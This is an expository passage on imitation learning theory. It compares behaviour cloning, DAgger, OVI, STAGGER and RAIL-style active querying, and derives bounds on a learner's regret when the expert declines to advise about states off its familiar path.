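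*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports similar results in robotics simulations. When the learner had only a partial view of the state, behaviour cloning got markedly worse with longer horizons, while DAgger degraded less. Cloning was competitive on easier tasks such as a simulated walker but fell behind on a humanoid and a dog. Foster and colleagues had found little dependence on the horizon in similar tasks where the learner could represent the expert. Together, these results suggest that the mismatch between learner and expert may matter more than a shortage of data.

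The robot arm that Boyalakuntla and colleagues trained may be another case, since its expert knew the exact position of every object. When they more than quadrupled the labels from the expert's own runs, to 111,555, the success rate rose only from 66.7% to 78.8%. With DAgger, it reached 87.1% after the expert's first round of labelling the learner's states (57,125 labels in total) and 90.7% with 111,555 labels. So the problem on this task was not simply a shortage of recordings, although the experiment cannot show whether a much larger set would have matched DAgger.

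Asking the expert also helps when the expert makes slips. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an expert that follows a good policy with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise acts according to some noise. The learner has to compete with the good policy itself. If η is 1% and the horizon T is 1,000 steps, only about one recorded ride in 23,000 is free of slips. Recordings therefore contain little information about the later part of a clean ride, and the researchers prove that the number of recordings needed can grow exponentially with T once η exceeds roughly 1/T.

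A learner that can ask the expert for advice does not have to wait for a recording free of mistakes. Because the learner chooses its own actions, an expert's mistake spoils one label without sending the learner off course. When the learner knows the noise, the number of rounds it needs grows only with T². Sriraman and colleagues tested a method based on this idea with language models on two tasks, adding 31 numbers modulo 7 and solving school mathematics problems. The method did far better than learning from recordings when the expert was noisy, and about as well when it was not.

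Continuous actions add another difficulty, because a learner that chooses a steering angle will almost never match the expert's exactly. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), compounding increases error by at most a factor related to the horizon squared when states and actions are discrete, but the growth can be exponential in continuous control. Changing the training procedure cannot always prevent this growth, so the paper studies changes to how the data are collected and how the learner carries out its actions.

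### Learning what the expert's choices are worth

A learner that cannot reproduce the expert's policy might still earn as much reward as the expert. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues assume only that the learner has a class 𝒬 of candidate functions that contains the expert's value function, Q_t(s, a) from the derivation above.

Modelling the expert's value function can be a much weaker requirement than modelling its policy. Suppose an expert riding a steady bicycle sometimes shifts their weight and sometimes does nothing, depending on the music they are listening to. A learner that copies the policy has to model the music, but the value function doesn't have to depend on the music because both actions are worth the same. The researchers construct a family of tasks with such irrelevant detail, in which any set of policies that covers all the experts must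 be exponentially large, while one two-dimensional class of value functions covers the whole family.

Their algorithm, OVI, learns a separate policy for each step and completes the first step before starting on the second. For step t it works as follows:

1. Run the finished policies for steps 1 to t − 1, note the state reached at step t, and ask the expert for an action there. Repeat this until there are enough labelled states.
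2. Start with a policy for step t that picks every action with equal probability.
3. Find the function in 𝒬 that makes the expert's answers look most superior to the current policy's choices.
4. Raise the probability of the actions that this function rates highly, multiplying each probability by e^(ηQ) and rescaling so that they add up to one. Here η is a small step size.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 K times, and take the average of the K policies as the final policy for step t.

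The learner sees no rewards, so it cannot tell which function in 𝒬 is the true one. It therefore prepares for the function that gives the expert the largest advantage. If that advantage is small, the expert's advantage under the true function is also small, and so is the regret, by the sum of differences derived earlier.

The states the learner reaches at step t depend only on its policies for earlier steps. Training one step at a time means those policies are already fixed, so the labelled states remain a fair sample while the learner revises its policy for step t.

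Let Δ be the regret we will accept and δ the probability of failure. Let A be the number of actions and Q_max the largest possible total reward in an episode. OVI then needs at most about

T⁵ · Q_max⁴ · log A · log(|𝒬|/δ) / Δ⁴

expert queries, leaving out constants and further logarithmic factors. Nobody would plan a training run with this formula, since T⁵ alone is 10¹⁵ for a 1,000-step ride. Its interest lies in what is missing from it: neither the number of states nor the number of possible expert policies appears. A variant that reuses the expert's labels cuts the queries to order T³Q_max² log(|𝒬|/δ)/Δ², although the learner still has to do as much riding of its own.

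### Why recordings are not enough for this

Viano and colleagues also prove that a learner with recordings alone cannot have a comparable guarantee. For any number X, they construct a family of two-step tasks with on the order of X states and a class 𝒬 of two functions. Any learner that relies only on recordings needs at least on the order of X/Δ of them in some task of the family. OVI solves these tasks with a single query, but the query is about a state the expert does not visit, so an expert familiar only with its own path would refuse to answer it.

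A second theorem concerns learners that derive their policy from value functions and so treat equally valued actions alike. In a task with three states and two steps, such a learner has regret of at least 1/4 no matter how many recordings it receives. The expert always picks the same one of two equally good actions, but the learner splits its choices evenly between them, so half the time it reaches a state that isn't in the recordings.

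Knowing the reward function isn't enough either, even for a learner that can ask. It identifies good states but not the actions that lead to them, and the researchers prove that the number of rounds can again grow with the number of states. The table shows when the amount of data can stay manageable, meaning that it grows polynomially with the horizon and only with the logarithm of the class size.

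| What the learner can represent | Recordings only | Questions about its own states |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function | No | No |
| The expert's value function | No | Yes, with OVI |
| The expert's policy | Yes, with behaviour cloning | Yes, with DAgger |

The negative results for recordings do not apply if the expert's own runs cover the state space widely enough. Value-based learning from recordings then also works, but the researchers do not expect such wide coverage often in practice.

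To test the theory, the researchers trained experts with reinforcement learning in four standard simulated control tasks. Each expert was a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The learners had two hidden layers of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 units and received either 10 expert trajectories or 10 rounds of labels on their own trajectories. The researchers repeated every comparison with 50 random seeds.

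With 64 units, behaviour cloning and DAgger did well in all four tasks. Both got worse as the learner's network shrank, whereas OVI still performed well with only two units per layer. SPOIL, an earlier value-based method that uses only recordings, generally declined faster than OVI. The benefit seems to come from combining value functions with questions to the expert, since neither did as well alone. However, the researchers ran a simplified version of OVI with a single policy for all steps, which the theorem does not cover. Network width is also only a rough measure of whether a learner can represent a policy.

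In a further simulation, DAgger's trajectories grew steadily more similar to the expert's. OVI reached the expert's level of reward sooner, but its trajectories stayed as different from the expert's as they had been at the start. A learner like OVI may therefore keep visiting states where only an expert that always answers would give advice.

### Paying for each answer

Foster and colleagues count episodes, but an expert who labels one of the learner's rides has to judge 1,000 states, and the learner may need only a few of those answers. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead. Their model assigns a cost of 1 to each recorded state-action pair, C ≥ 1 to each answer to a question, and 0 to the learner's own riding. Recording N_off rides of T states each and asking N_int questions therefore costs T · N_off + C · N_int.

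Their algorithm, STAGGER, is a version of DAgger that asks the expert one question per episode. The learner runs an episode with its current policy, picks one of the visited states at random, asks the expert about it and updates the policy before the next episode. Each answer therefore affects the next question, whereas when an expert labels a whole episode of 1,000 states, the first answer cannot influence which states the other 999 questions are about. After training, the learner keeps all the policies it has used and picks one at random for each new episode.

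Li and Zhang assume that the expert does not act at random and that its policy is one of the B policies available to the learner. With probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ uT · (ln B + 2 ln(1/δ)) / N_int.

For the same money, behaviour cloning could have C · N_int / T recorded rides, which would give it regret of order RT ln B / (C · N_int). STAGGER therefore has the better guarantee when C is well below R/u. On the bicycle with stabilisers, R/u is 1,000/5 = 200, so an answer could cost many times as much as a recorded pair and still be worth buying. On the ordinary bicycle, u is near 1,000 and the ratio is about 1, so the theorem gives no reason to ask the expert.

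This restores a general advantage to asking the expert, even when the learner can represent the expert's policy perfectly. It does not contradict Foster and colleagues, because a learner can use fewer labels without using fewer episodes.

Li and Zhang compared STAGGER with behaviour cloning on four simulated robots (Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D), using 1,000-step episodes and neural-network experts. When a label cost the same for both methods, STAGGER performed better and varied less between runs. It matched or beat behaviour cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, though the gains were smaller for Ant and Hopper. The theorem covers discrete actions, but these robots have continuous ones, so the experiments support the general idea more than the formula.

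In practice a learner often has some recordings before it asks the expert anything. WARM-STAGGER first discards every policy that contradicts a recording and then runs STAGGER on the rest. Li and Zhang prove that its regret is not much worse than the better of learning from recordings alone and running STAGGER alone, each with its share of the data. On the simulated robots, they gave every method the same total budget and counted each answer as two recorded pairs. WARM-STAGGER did better than either source alone when the budget was suitably split between recordings and questions.

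They also constructed a task where the combination is far better. A driver normally travels along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong action sends the driver over it permanently. Occasionally, the driver lands by chance on a safe slope. From there, the expert's action leads back to the edge, while a wrong action leads to a rest area, which the driver can leave only by knowing the right action. The expert never takes a wrong action on the slope, so no recording shows how to leave the rest area.

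Behaviour cloning has to learn the right action almost everywhere on the slope, because a single error there leaves it stuck for the rest of the episode. STAGGER without recordings repeatedly goes over the cliff before it learns to drive along the edge. WARM-STAGGER learns the edge from recordings, enters the rest area by mistake and queries the expert on how to leave. With S states, it matches the expert at a total cost of order S + C, ignoring logarithmic factors. Behaviour cloning and STAGGER can still have regret proportional to T with budgets of order TS and TSC respectively.

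Li and Zhang simulated a version with 200 edge states, 1,000 slope states and 100-step episodes. Behaviour cloning performed poorly even when its recordings covered 80% of the slope. WARM-STAGGER outperformed both alternatives when it started with 800 recorded pairs, but with only 200 it first had to explore the edge for itself. Its advantage depends on the expert's answer about the rest area. If the expert declined to answer, the learner would have to master the whole slope instead.

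## What is lost when the expert is silent off the path

In Li and Zhang's cliff-edge task, only one action leads out of the rest area, and an expert who declines to advise there withholds it. Nothing is lost when the expert declines to advise about a bicycle lying on the ground, because no action will raise it. Most tasks fall between these two. In the comparisons below, the expert who always answers and the one who abstains follow the same policy and give the same answers inside K, and they differ only outside it.

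No published paper appears to prove a bound on regret or label complexity for an imitation expert who can decline to advise. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, tabulate upper and lower bounds for imitation learning, and every entry counts recorded expert trajectories, episodes the learner runs without advice, or both. This section's conclusions about abstaining experts are therefore inferred from proofs about other kinds of experts.

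### Nothing lost: a bad state with no way out

Rajaraman and colleagues proved the lower bound of order |S|T²/N in 2020 using a simple task. One of its |S| states is common, one is a bad state b, and the other |S| − 2 are rare. Each rare state comes up with probability 1/(N + 1) at any step, where N is the number of episodes available for learning. In every state except b, the expert's action earns one point, and the environment then draws the next state at random from the states other than b. Any other action earns nothing and leads to b, where no action earns points or leads to another state.

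In the proof, the expert has a separate, randomly chosen rule for each state at each step, so knowing one rule does not help the learner guess another.

The expert always scores T. The learner gets into trouble when it meets a rare state that did not come up at the same step in any of the N episodes. For a given rare state and step, the chance that all N episodes missed it is (1 − 1/(N + 1))^N, or about 37%. The learner then has to guess, and with A actions it guesses wrong with probability 1 − 1/A. At each step, the chance of a wrong guess is therefore about

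ε ≈ 0.37 · (1 − 1/A) · (|S| − 2)/(N + 1),

which is of order |S|/N. A wrong guess at step t costs the point for that step and for every later one, so the expected regret is

Tε + (T − 1)ε(1 − ε) + (T − 2)ε(1 − ε)² + … + ε(1 − ε)^(T−1).

While Tε is small, this sum is close to T²ε/2, which gives the order |S|T²/N.

For example, with 100 rare states, five actions, a horizon of T = 1,000 and N = 99,999 expert episodes, ε is about 0.00029 and the learner loses about 134 points per episode. Doubling the horizon to 2,000 raises the loss to about 489 points, roughly 3.6 times as much.

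Asking the expert does not help. A learner that tries something other than the expert's action lands in b and learns nothing more in that episode. It learns the most by asking at every step and obeying, which produces the same data as a recording. Behaviour cloning achieves regret of order |S|T²/N from N recordings, so in the worst case no learner can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Rajaraman and colleagues note that other methods may still do better on the more structured tasks found in practice.

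Now suppose that the expert abstains in b and answers everywhere else. K is closed, because the expert's action never leads to b. An answer in b would not help the learner, since no action there has any effect and the expert's rule for b is uninformative about its other rules. The learner could make up a random answer for b and do exactly as well as with an expert that always answers. It also learns nothing from the refusal, because K is the same whatever the expert's policy. The bound |S|T²/N therefore holds for both experts.

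The bound depends on restricting the learner's questions to states it reaches. If it could ask about any state at any step, as Judah and colleagues' learner can, it could ask about all 101 states other than b at each of the 1,000 steps. Either expert would answer all 101,000 questions, and the learner would have no regret.

It also depends on the learner not knowing where actions lead. A learner that knew this could work out the expert's choice in every state, because only that action avoids b. Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm for tasks in general, MIMIC-MD, which requires the learner to know all the transition probabilities. It splits the recordings into two halves and copies the expert exactly in every state that appears in the first half. In the remaining states, it chooses actions so that episodes that reach any of these states visit each state, and take each action there, about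 as often as in the second half. This reduces the regret to order |S|T^(3/2)/N. With the numbers above and leaving out constants, the regret falls from about 1,000 points to 32, without any advice about off-path states.

A learner can also discover where actions lead by acting without advice, but this may take a very large number of episodes. Li and colleagues list a 2023 method that reaches a regret of Δ with the same order of recordings as MIMIC-MD, plus on the order of T³|S|²A/Δ² episodes of its own. In the example, a regret of 10 points would require about 500 billion of these additional episodes.

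### Much lost: a short way back

Suppose instead that a mistake leads to the first of three off-path states. In each of these, one action leads onwards, and from the third it leads back to the path. The learner earns one point for each step on the path and nothing for steps off it. The episode has 1,000 steps, and the learner makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step on the path.

An expert who always answers can teach the learner the way back to the path with three answers. If the learner then follows it without error, it loses three points for each mistake that takes it off the path. It makes at most 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 such mistake per episode on average, so it loses about 3 points.

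An abstaining expert whose K is only the path refuses in all three states. Suppose the learner never finds the way back. It is still on the path at step t only if it made no mistake in the t − 1 steps before, which has probability 0.999^(t−1). Its expected score is

1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + … + 0.999^999 = (1 − 0.999^1000) / 0.001 ≈ 632,

so it loses about 368 points. The three missing answers cost it about 365 points in every episode.

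That figure assumes that the learner never gets back by luck. A learner that guesses at random among five actions gets through the three states in 15 steps on average if a wrong guess leaves it where it is. If every wrong guess sends it back to the first of the three, it needs 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 steps on average. A learner that makes the same wrong choice every time never gets back. The expert's silence therefore does the most harm when the way back is hard to find by chance, or when the learner does not vary its guesses.

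Li and Zhang make lucky guesses unlikely by giving their cliff-edge task at least 10T actions, so a learner that guesses throughout an episode has at most a 10% chance of ever guessing right. Their proof also requires at least 160 times as many states on the slope as on the edge. If there are fewer than 1/160 as many recorded episodes as slope states, behaviour cloning has regret of at least T/2 with probability at least one half. With enough recordings to cover the edge and at most three answers from the expert, WARM-STAGGER matches the expert with probability at least one half.

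The expert in that theorem always answers, but part of the proof also applies to one who declines to advise about the rest area. Consider a learner that has labels for at most a tenth of the slope and acts at random wherever it has no label. The proof multiplies four numbers:

- The learner reaches the slope within the first fifth of the episode with probability at least 0.79.
- It arrives at an unlabelled slope state with probability at least 0.9.
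- It guesses wrong there and never finds the way out of the rest area with probability at least 0.9.
- It then earns nothing for at least 0.8T steps.

The product is about 0.51T, whether the labels came from recordings or from questions. So with 32,000 slope states, a learner whose expert is silent about the rest area has regret above T/2 until it has labels for more than 3,200 of those states. An expert that always answers can remove the problem with a single answer about the rest area.

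However, the requirement to act at random is a real restriction. A learner that remembered which actions it had already tried in the rest area could test about T of them per episode. With 10T actions, it would find the exit within about ten episodes, and would recognise the exit because it leads back to states where the expert gives advice. The expert's silence would waste some of this learner's practice but need not cause lasting regret.

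### In between: how many mistakes leave K

An expert familiar with some of the states around the path can help with some mistakes and not others. The bound derived here, which does not come from a published paper, shows how the regret depends on the proportion. It makes five assumptions:

1. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1.
2. The episode starts in K, and K is closed under the expert.
3. The expert's policy does not involve chance.
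4. In any given state in K, a wrong action either always leads out of K or never does.
5. A mistake that stays inside K costs at most u points if the expert acts from then on.

Let m be the average number of mistakes per episode, up to and including the one that first takes the learner out of K. If the learner never leaves K, all its mistakes in that episode count. Let ε be the learner's error rate over the same stretch, so m is at most εT. The expert would answer in every state in this stretch. Let λ be the share of these mistakes that take the learner out of K.

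Because K is closed, the learner can leave it only by making a mistake. An episode contains at most one first exit, so the probability that the learner leaves K at all is λm.

Write V_t(s) for the total reward that the expert would collect on average from step t onwards, starting in state s. If the learner receives reward r_t at step t and moves from s_t to s_(t+1), then its regret is the average of the sum over all steps of

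V_t(s_t) − r_t − V_(t+1)(s_(t+1)),

because all the intermediate values cancel. There are three kinds of contribution:

- Before the exit, a step on which the learner acts as the expert would contributes zero on average.
- A mistake that stays inside K contributes at most u on average, by assumption 5.
- From the exit onwards, the terms add up to what the expert would have earned from the last state in K minus what the learner actually earns. This is at most T.

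Adding these up gives

regret ≤ (1 − λ)m · u + λm · T ≤ ((1 − λ)u + λT) · εT.

The proof uses the expert's behaviour only inside K, so the bound holds even if the expert has no policy for the states where they decline to advise.

The table applies it to the example with T = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and u = 3. The last column is the expected loss if a mistake that leaves K is irreversible and any other mistake loses exactly three points.

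| Share of mistakes that leave K (λ) | Bound on regret | Loss in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | About 3 |
| 0.1 | 102.7 | About 51 |
| 1 | 1,000 | About 368 |

The bound is loose for larger λ because it counts a loss of the full 1,000 points for every exit, even one near the end of the episode. When λ = 1, it also counts one exit per episode, although only 63% of episodes contain a mistake.

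When λ = 0, the formula reduces to uTε, the bound for a learner whose expert always answers. When λ = 1, it reduces to T²ε, the bound for a learner whose error rate is known only on the expert's path. The bound rises steeply even when λ is small. In the example, exits already account for half of the bound when λ is 0.3%, and λ must be no more than about 0.7% to guarantee a regret of at most 10 points. If the instructor can advise on only nine mistakes out of ten, the bound is about 34 times as high as it would be if the instructor could advise on all ten.

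The learner can estimate these quantities with an abstaining expert's help. It completes a batch of rides, then asks about the states in each ride in order until the expert first refuses. The proportion of rides with a refusal estimates λm, and the average number of disagreements before the refusal estimates m. If the expert refuses somewhere in 20 out of 1,000 rides, exits add about 20 points to the bound. Bisection takes fewer queries but does not give these estimates, because it can miss exits and does not count the mistakes inside K.

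Two of the assumptions are easy to relax. If it is random whether a wrong action leads out of K, a similar argument gives a bound of (u + λT) · εT, but u must then also cover how the expert would act outside K. If K is not closed, the learner may leave it while doing exactly what the expert would have done, so the bound needs an extra term of up to T times the probability of leaving this way. The extra term is zero if the learner leaves K by starting a fall that nothing can prevent, because the expert would have earned nothing more from there either.

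### The most that off-path advice can save

The examples above fix the error rate at one mistake per 1,000 steps. With enough recordings, a learner that is able to represent the expert's policy can do much better. By the whole-ride argument in the previous section, a learner that chooses among 2^20 candidate policies (about a million) using 1,000 expert trajectories departs from the expert, with 95% confidence, in at most

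(ln 2^20 + ln 20) / 1,000 = (13.86 + 3.00) / 1,000 ≈ 1.7%

of episodes, so its regret is at most about 17 points out of 1,000.

The learner gets this guarantee without any off-path advice, so an expert who always answers could reduce its loss here by at most 17 points. The learner that lost 368 points made a mistake in 63% of its episodes. With a million candidates, about 27 recordings are enough to guarantee a mistake rate no higher than that. The general theorem in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* gives a bound of about 140 points for the same numbers. Its constants are larger because it covers behaviour cloning with the logarithmic penalty.

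If K is closed, a learner that always asks the expert and follows its advice stays inside K, so its episodes are as good as recordings. Any upper bound for recordings therefore also holds with an abstaining expert, although producing 1,000 episodes this way takes a million answers.

The guarantee fails if the expert's policy is not among the candidates. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* shows that if the best candidate disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε₀ of on-path states, behaviour cloning that minimises the number of disagreements can incur additional regret of order RTε₀, where R is the largest possible total reward. With R = T = 1,000 and ε₀ = 0.001, RTε₀ is 1,000 points, and further recordings do not reduce it. The factor of T disappears under a stricter measure of mismatch that compares whole trajectories. A learner with a persistent error rate depends on recovering from its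 mistakes, so the share of mistakes that take it out of K matters again.

### Why an abstaining expert is more than a set of recordings

Lower bounds for learning from recordings do not automatically apply when the learner can query an expert who may abstain, because the learner chooses what to ask. Suppose two candidate experts ride identically except in a gust of wind that occurs once in 10,000 rides. A learner with recordings may need about 10,000 of them to tell which expert it is copying. If the learner can ask about any state, one question about the gust is enough, and either expert would answer it because the gust is on the path.

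A learner may also benefit from asking the expert about an off-path state. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* describes a task with two candidate policies and a special state that the expert never visits, where the expert's action would reveal which policy is correct. A learner that deliberately visits this state can match the expert after a number of episodes of order log(1/δ), where δ is the probability of failure. Any learner that has only n recordings of the expert can be left with regret of order T/n, and so can DAgger, because it does not seek out the special state.

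An abstaining expert provides the same benefit if the special state is in K. If the state is outside K, and K is the same for both candidates, the learner can't use the refusal to tell them apart and loses that benefit. The same applies to the single off-path question that OVI uses to avoid the lower bound for recordings in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*.

Asking questions also has an advantage over recordings when the expert's actions are noisy. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) proves that an amount of recorded data polynomial in T can be insufficient for learning from a noisy expert, and gives an algorithm that succeeds by asking selected questions, which the expert always answers. The paper also points out that a direct guarantee for DAgger would require the expert to have a clear preference in every state the learner might visit. An expert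 with no view about unfamiliar states would not meet that requirement.

Refusals can even make an abstaining expert more informative than one who always answers. Suppose that only one of the two riders who differ in the gust has practised steep leans. If the learner knows this and asks about a steep lean, an answer identifies the rider who has practised, and a refusal identifies the other. If both riders always answered and happened to name the same action, the question would not distinguish them.

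For this reason, lower bounds proved for experts who always answer also need checking before anyone applies them to an expert who may abstain. They still hold if the learner knows K in advance and K is the same for every expert it might copy. A learner whose expert always answers could then ignore the answers about states outside K, leaving it with the same information as a learner whose expert abstains there. The task with the bad state b meets this condition, but the example of the two riders with different training does not.

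## Choosing questions when some will be refused

An abstaining expert refuses every question about states outside K, so a learner with a limited question budget may use it up before it has learned the task. Researchers have mostly studied how to choose questions for experts who answer all of them. With an abstaining expert, some of their methods would lead to far more refusals than others.

### Why uncertainty is a poor guide

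A standard rule in classification is to ask about the item the learner is least sure of. **Query by committee** finds this item by training several classifiers, each on a different random resample of the labelled data, and picking the item they disagree on most.

Suppose we train a committee of five policies on a few labelled states of the bicycle. The policies agree about gentle leans, which their training data cover. The data include no bicycles lying on their sides, so the policies' votes on those states are more or less arbitrary. A learner following the rule will therefore ask about fallen bicycles, although no answer will improve its riding.

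Judah and colleagues tested this rule on the bicycle task, treating every possible state as equally important. Almost all of the learner's questions were about bicycles that had already fallen or could not be kept from falling. A learner that picked states at random did the same, and both rode badly. The expert in this test answered every question, but an abstaining expert would have refused nearly all of them, leaving the learner with little more than its initial data.

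The rule goes wrong because it ignores how likely the learner is to need the answer. The learner has no sample of the states the expert visits, so Judah and colleagues instead use the states the learner visits, which become a better substitute as the learner improves.

### RAIL

Their theoretical algorithm is called RAIL, for Reduction-based Active Imitation Learning. It starts with an arbitrary policy and repeats three steps T times, where T is also the number of steps in an episode:

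1. Run the current policy in the simulator and collect the states it visits. This uses no questions.
2. Give those states to an active learning algorithm for classification, which chooses some of them to ask the expert about.
3. Stop when the resulting policy disagrees with the expert in at most a fraction ε of the visited states, and use it as the current policy in the next round.

The starting policy may ride terribly, but its rides begin in the same states as the expert's. The policy from round 1 therefore learns the expert's first action, so its second state is usually one the expert would also have reached. The policy from round 2 can learn what to do there, and so on.

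To turn this into a bound, consider the probability that the policy from round t would match the expert's first t actions. In round 1 this is at least 1 − Tε, because in the worst case all the permitted errors fall on the first step. Each later round can lower it by at most another Tε. After T rounds the policy matches the expert for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − T²ε, and an episode where it doesn't can cost at most T points. Therefore

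regret ≤ εT³.

This is T times worse than the T²ε bound for a policy trained on the expert's own states. With T = 1,000, a regret of at most 10 points requires ε to be 10⁻⁸, or one error in 100 million states.

Such a strict target is practical for RAIL only if the active learning algorithm is very efficient. Finding a threshold on a line to within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 labels at random points, but only about ten if the learner chooses the points by bisection. The same reduction can apply to richer problems, so that an error rate of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) labels instead of 1/ε. This requires that the learner can represent the expert's policy, and that the region where the remaining candidates disagree shrinks steadily as the learner rules candidates out.

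Let Δ be the regret we will accept. In the favourable case, RAIL needs on the order of T · log(T³/Δ) answers. Judah and colleagues compare this with T³/Δ for passive learning, the best figure known at the time. (They use ε for both the regret and the error rate, so their formulas have ε in place of Δ.) With T = 1,000 and Δ = 10, and ignoring constants, RAIL needs about 18,000 answers and passive learning needs 100 million.

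The comparison looks less one-sided under the later argument, which treats each recorded ride as a single example. Passive learning then needs on the order of T/Δ rides, or T²/Δ labelled states. In this example that is 100,000 states, close enough to 18,000 for the omitted constants to matter.

RAIL can also do worse than passive learning. If choosing the questions brings no saving, RAIL needs on the order of T⁴/Δ answers, or 100 billion here. Judah and colleagues left open whether some algorithm could keep the large saving in good cases without ever doing worse than passive learning.

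### What refusals do to the theorem

The εT³ theorem assumes an expert who always answers, but a version also holds for an expert who abstains. The following argument is not from a published paper. RAIL's proof follows rides on which the learner has so far matched the expert. Every state on such a ride is on the expert's path, so it is in K. Disagreements outside K therefore don't affect the bound, and the learner can skip the states where the expert refuses. The bound is still εT³, but ε now measures only errors inside K.

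Refusals can increase the number of questions an active learning algorithm asks. Suppose the algorithm asks about a state whenever the candidates that fit all the answers so far disagree about it. Inside K, each answer removes some candidates and reduces the disagreement. Outside K, the expert never answers, so the disagreement remains and the algorithm asks about every disputed state it draws there.

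To reach the required accuracy, the algorithm must sample on the order of T³/Δ states in each round. In the example, if half of these states are outside K and still in dispute, the expert refuses about 50 million questions per round and 50 billion over all the rounds. The expert still gives only about 18,000 answers, and so spends nearly all their time refusing. Label complexity hardly changes because it includes only answers.

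The learner can avoid most of this by learning the border of K. Each answer or refusal shows whether a state is inside K. If the border is as easy to learn as the policy, the learner needs roughly another 18,000 questions to locate it, and can then stop asking about states outside K. If the border is irregular, or the expert is inconsistent near it, the learner saves fewer questions, or none.

### RAIL-DA

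RAIL would be wasteful in practice even if the expert always answered. It discards its labels after each round, and its early rounds ask a full set of questions about states that only a bad policy visits. Hanczor (2018) found the same problem in DAgger, where early policies visit states unlike those of the final policy, and proposed updating the policy more often.

Judah and colleagues' practical version, RAIL-DA, keeps all its labels (DA stands for data aggregation) and asks only one question per round:

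1. Draw five random resamples of the labelled data and train a policy on each.
2. Run each of the five policies once in the simulator and pool all the states they visit.
3. Estimate how densely the pool covers the neighbourhood of each state.
4. Train a second committee of five policies in the same way, and measure how divided its votes are about each state in the pool.
5. Multiply the density by the disagreement, and ask the expert about the state with the highest product.
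6. Add the answer to the data and start again.

The measure of disagreement is the entropy of the votes, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of the committee that chooses each action. It is 0 if all five policies agree, 0.67 if they split three to two, and 1.33 if they split two, one, one and one.

**Density-weighted querying** scores each kind of state by multiplying its share of the pool by the committee's disagreement about it. Suppose a gentle lean accounts for 10% of the pool and splits the committee three to two. Its score is 0.10 × 0.67 = 0.067. One kind of crash accounts for 1% of the pool and splits the committee two, one, one and one, so its score is 0.01 × 1.33 = 0.013. The learner asks about the lean, although the committee is more divided about the crash.

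Using five policies to build the pool helps because all five pass through similar states early in the ride, making those states dense, while each policy tends to crash in its own way. With a single policy, every state along the ride would count equally, including the hundreds after the fall. The method works less well if the crashes are alike. The density comes from the learner's rides, so a position on the ground that all five policies soon end up in will be the densest part of the pool.

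### Five tests with an expert who always answers

Judah and colleagues tested RAIL-DA on five kinds of task. In one, cart-pole, a cart moves left or right to balance a pole for 5,000 steps. As in the bicycle task, the episode continues after a failure, so a learner can collect thousands of useless states.

RAIL-DA reached the best possible performance on cart-pole with 30 to 35 questions. Passive learning, in which the learner asks at every step from the start and follows the advice, needed about 100 to get close. The expert's choice between left and right depends almost entirely on which way the pole is rotating. RAIL-DA asked mostly about states near the point where the choice changes, while the passive learner asked many questions whose answers it could have predicted.

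On the bicycle task, RAIL-DA reached the expert's level after just over 50 questions. Results got steadily worse as the number of questions per round rose from 10 to 50 to 100. With 100 per round, the first 100 questions all concerned states visited by policies that soon crashed, and performance fell as the learner trained on the answers. An expert who declined to answer those questions might have helped the learner.

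Removing the density weighting made the results worse on cart-pole, the bicycle and Wargus, a strategy game in which the learner controls one of five soldiers in a battle. Passive learning did well in Wargus for about 20 questions and then stopped improving, because it learned little from the rest of the expert's battle. RAIL-DA kept finding useful questions, as did confidence-based autonomy, an older method in which the learner asks whenever its confidence drops below a threshold. On cart-pole, however, the older method's confidence rose too soon, and it stopped asking before it had learned to balance the pole well. Judah and colleagues had started every learner with very little data, and the older method improved when they gave it more.

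The results were different in the driving task, where the learner steers a car through traffic on a five-lane highway by moving left, moving right or staying in lane. The learner that asked wherever its committee disagreed, ignoring how often states came up, did about as well as RAIL-DA. Even random questions worked better than passive learning. Judah and colleagues explain that labels from most driving states, including those the expert rarely visits, help the learner learn the expert's policy. A car in an awkward position among other cars can still be steered, and the right move there probably follows the same principles as elsewhere.

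The fifth kind of task was to predict the stress or sound of each letter in a word, from left to right. RAIL-DA again did well, and choosing questions at random or purely by uncertainty worked better than it had on the bicycle task.

The experts in these tests were computer programs or, in the last task, a labelled set of words, and the learner received an answer to every question. Refusals would have hindered the learner much more in some tasks than in others. In the bicycle task, an expert who refused to answer questions about falls would have withheld almost nothing useful. In the driving task, an expert who knew only their own path would have withheld many of the labels that made random questions worthwhile. But a human driver would probably recognise most of those traffic situations, so K may be much wider in driving than on the bicycle.

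### The one algorithm that used refusals

RAIL-DA has no way to record a refusal. When the expert declines, the labelled data stay the same, so the next two committees come from the same data as the last two. They behave in much the same way, disagree about much the same states, and are likely to lead the learner back to a question it has just asked. A few dense, disputed states outside K could use up the whole budget.

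Three of the researchers, Judah, Fern and Dietterich, had already tried an algorithm that avoids this. They presented it in "Active Imitation Learning via State Queries" at a 2011 workshop on reducing the cost of labels, according to Oregon State University's *Project Description*. It appears to be the only imitation learning algorithm that has used an expert's refusals to choose its questions.

The only known description of its design is a short one in the 2014 paper, which gives no formula or results. The learner used a Bayesian method, keeping a probability distribution over possible policies and updating it as answers came in. Refusals did not change this distribution and affected only which questions the learner asked later.

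One simple way to get this effect is to train an additional classifier on the replies, with "answered" and "refused" as its two categories, and multiply each state's score by the predicted chance of an answer. The numbers in this example are invented:

| State | Share of pool | Disagreement | Density × disagreement | Chance of an answer | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle lean | 10% | 0.67 | 0.067 | 95% | 0.064 |
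| Steep wobble | 8% | 1.05 | 0.084 | 50% | 0.042 |
| Lying on the ground | 30% | 1.33 | 0.400 | 2% | 0.008 |

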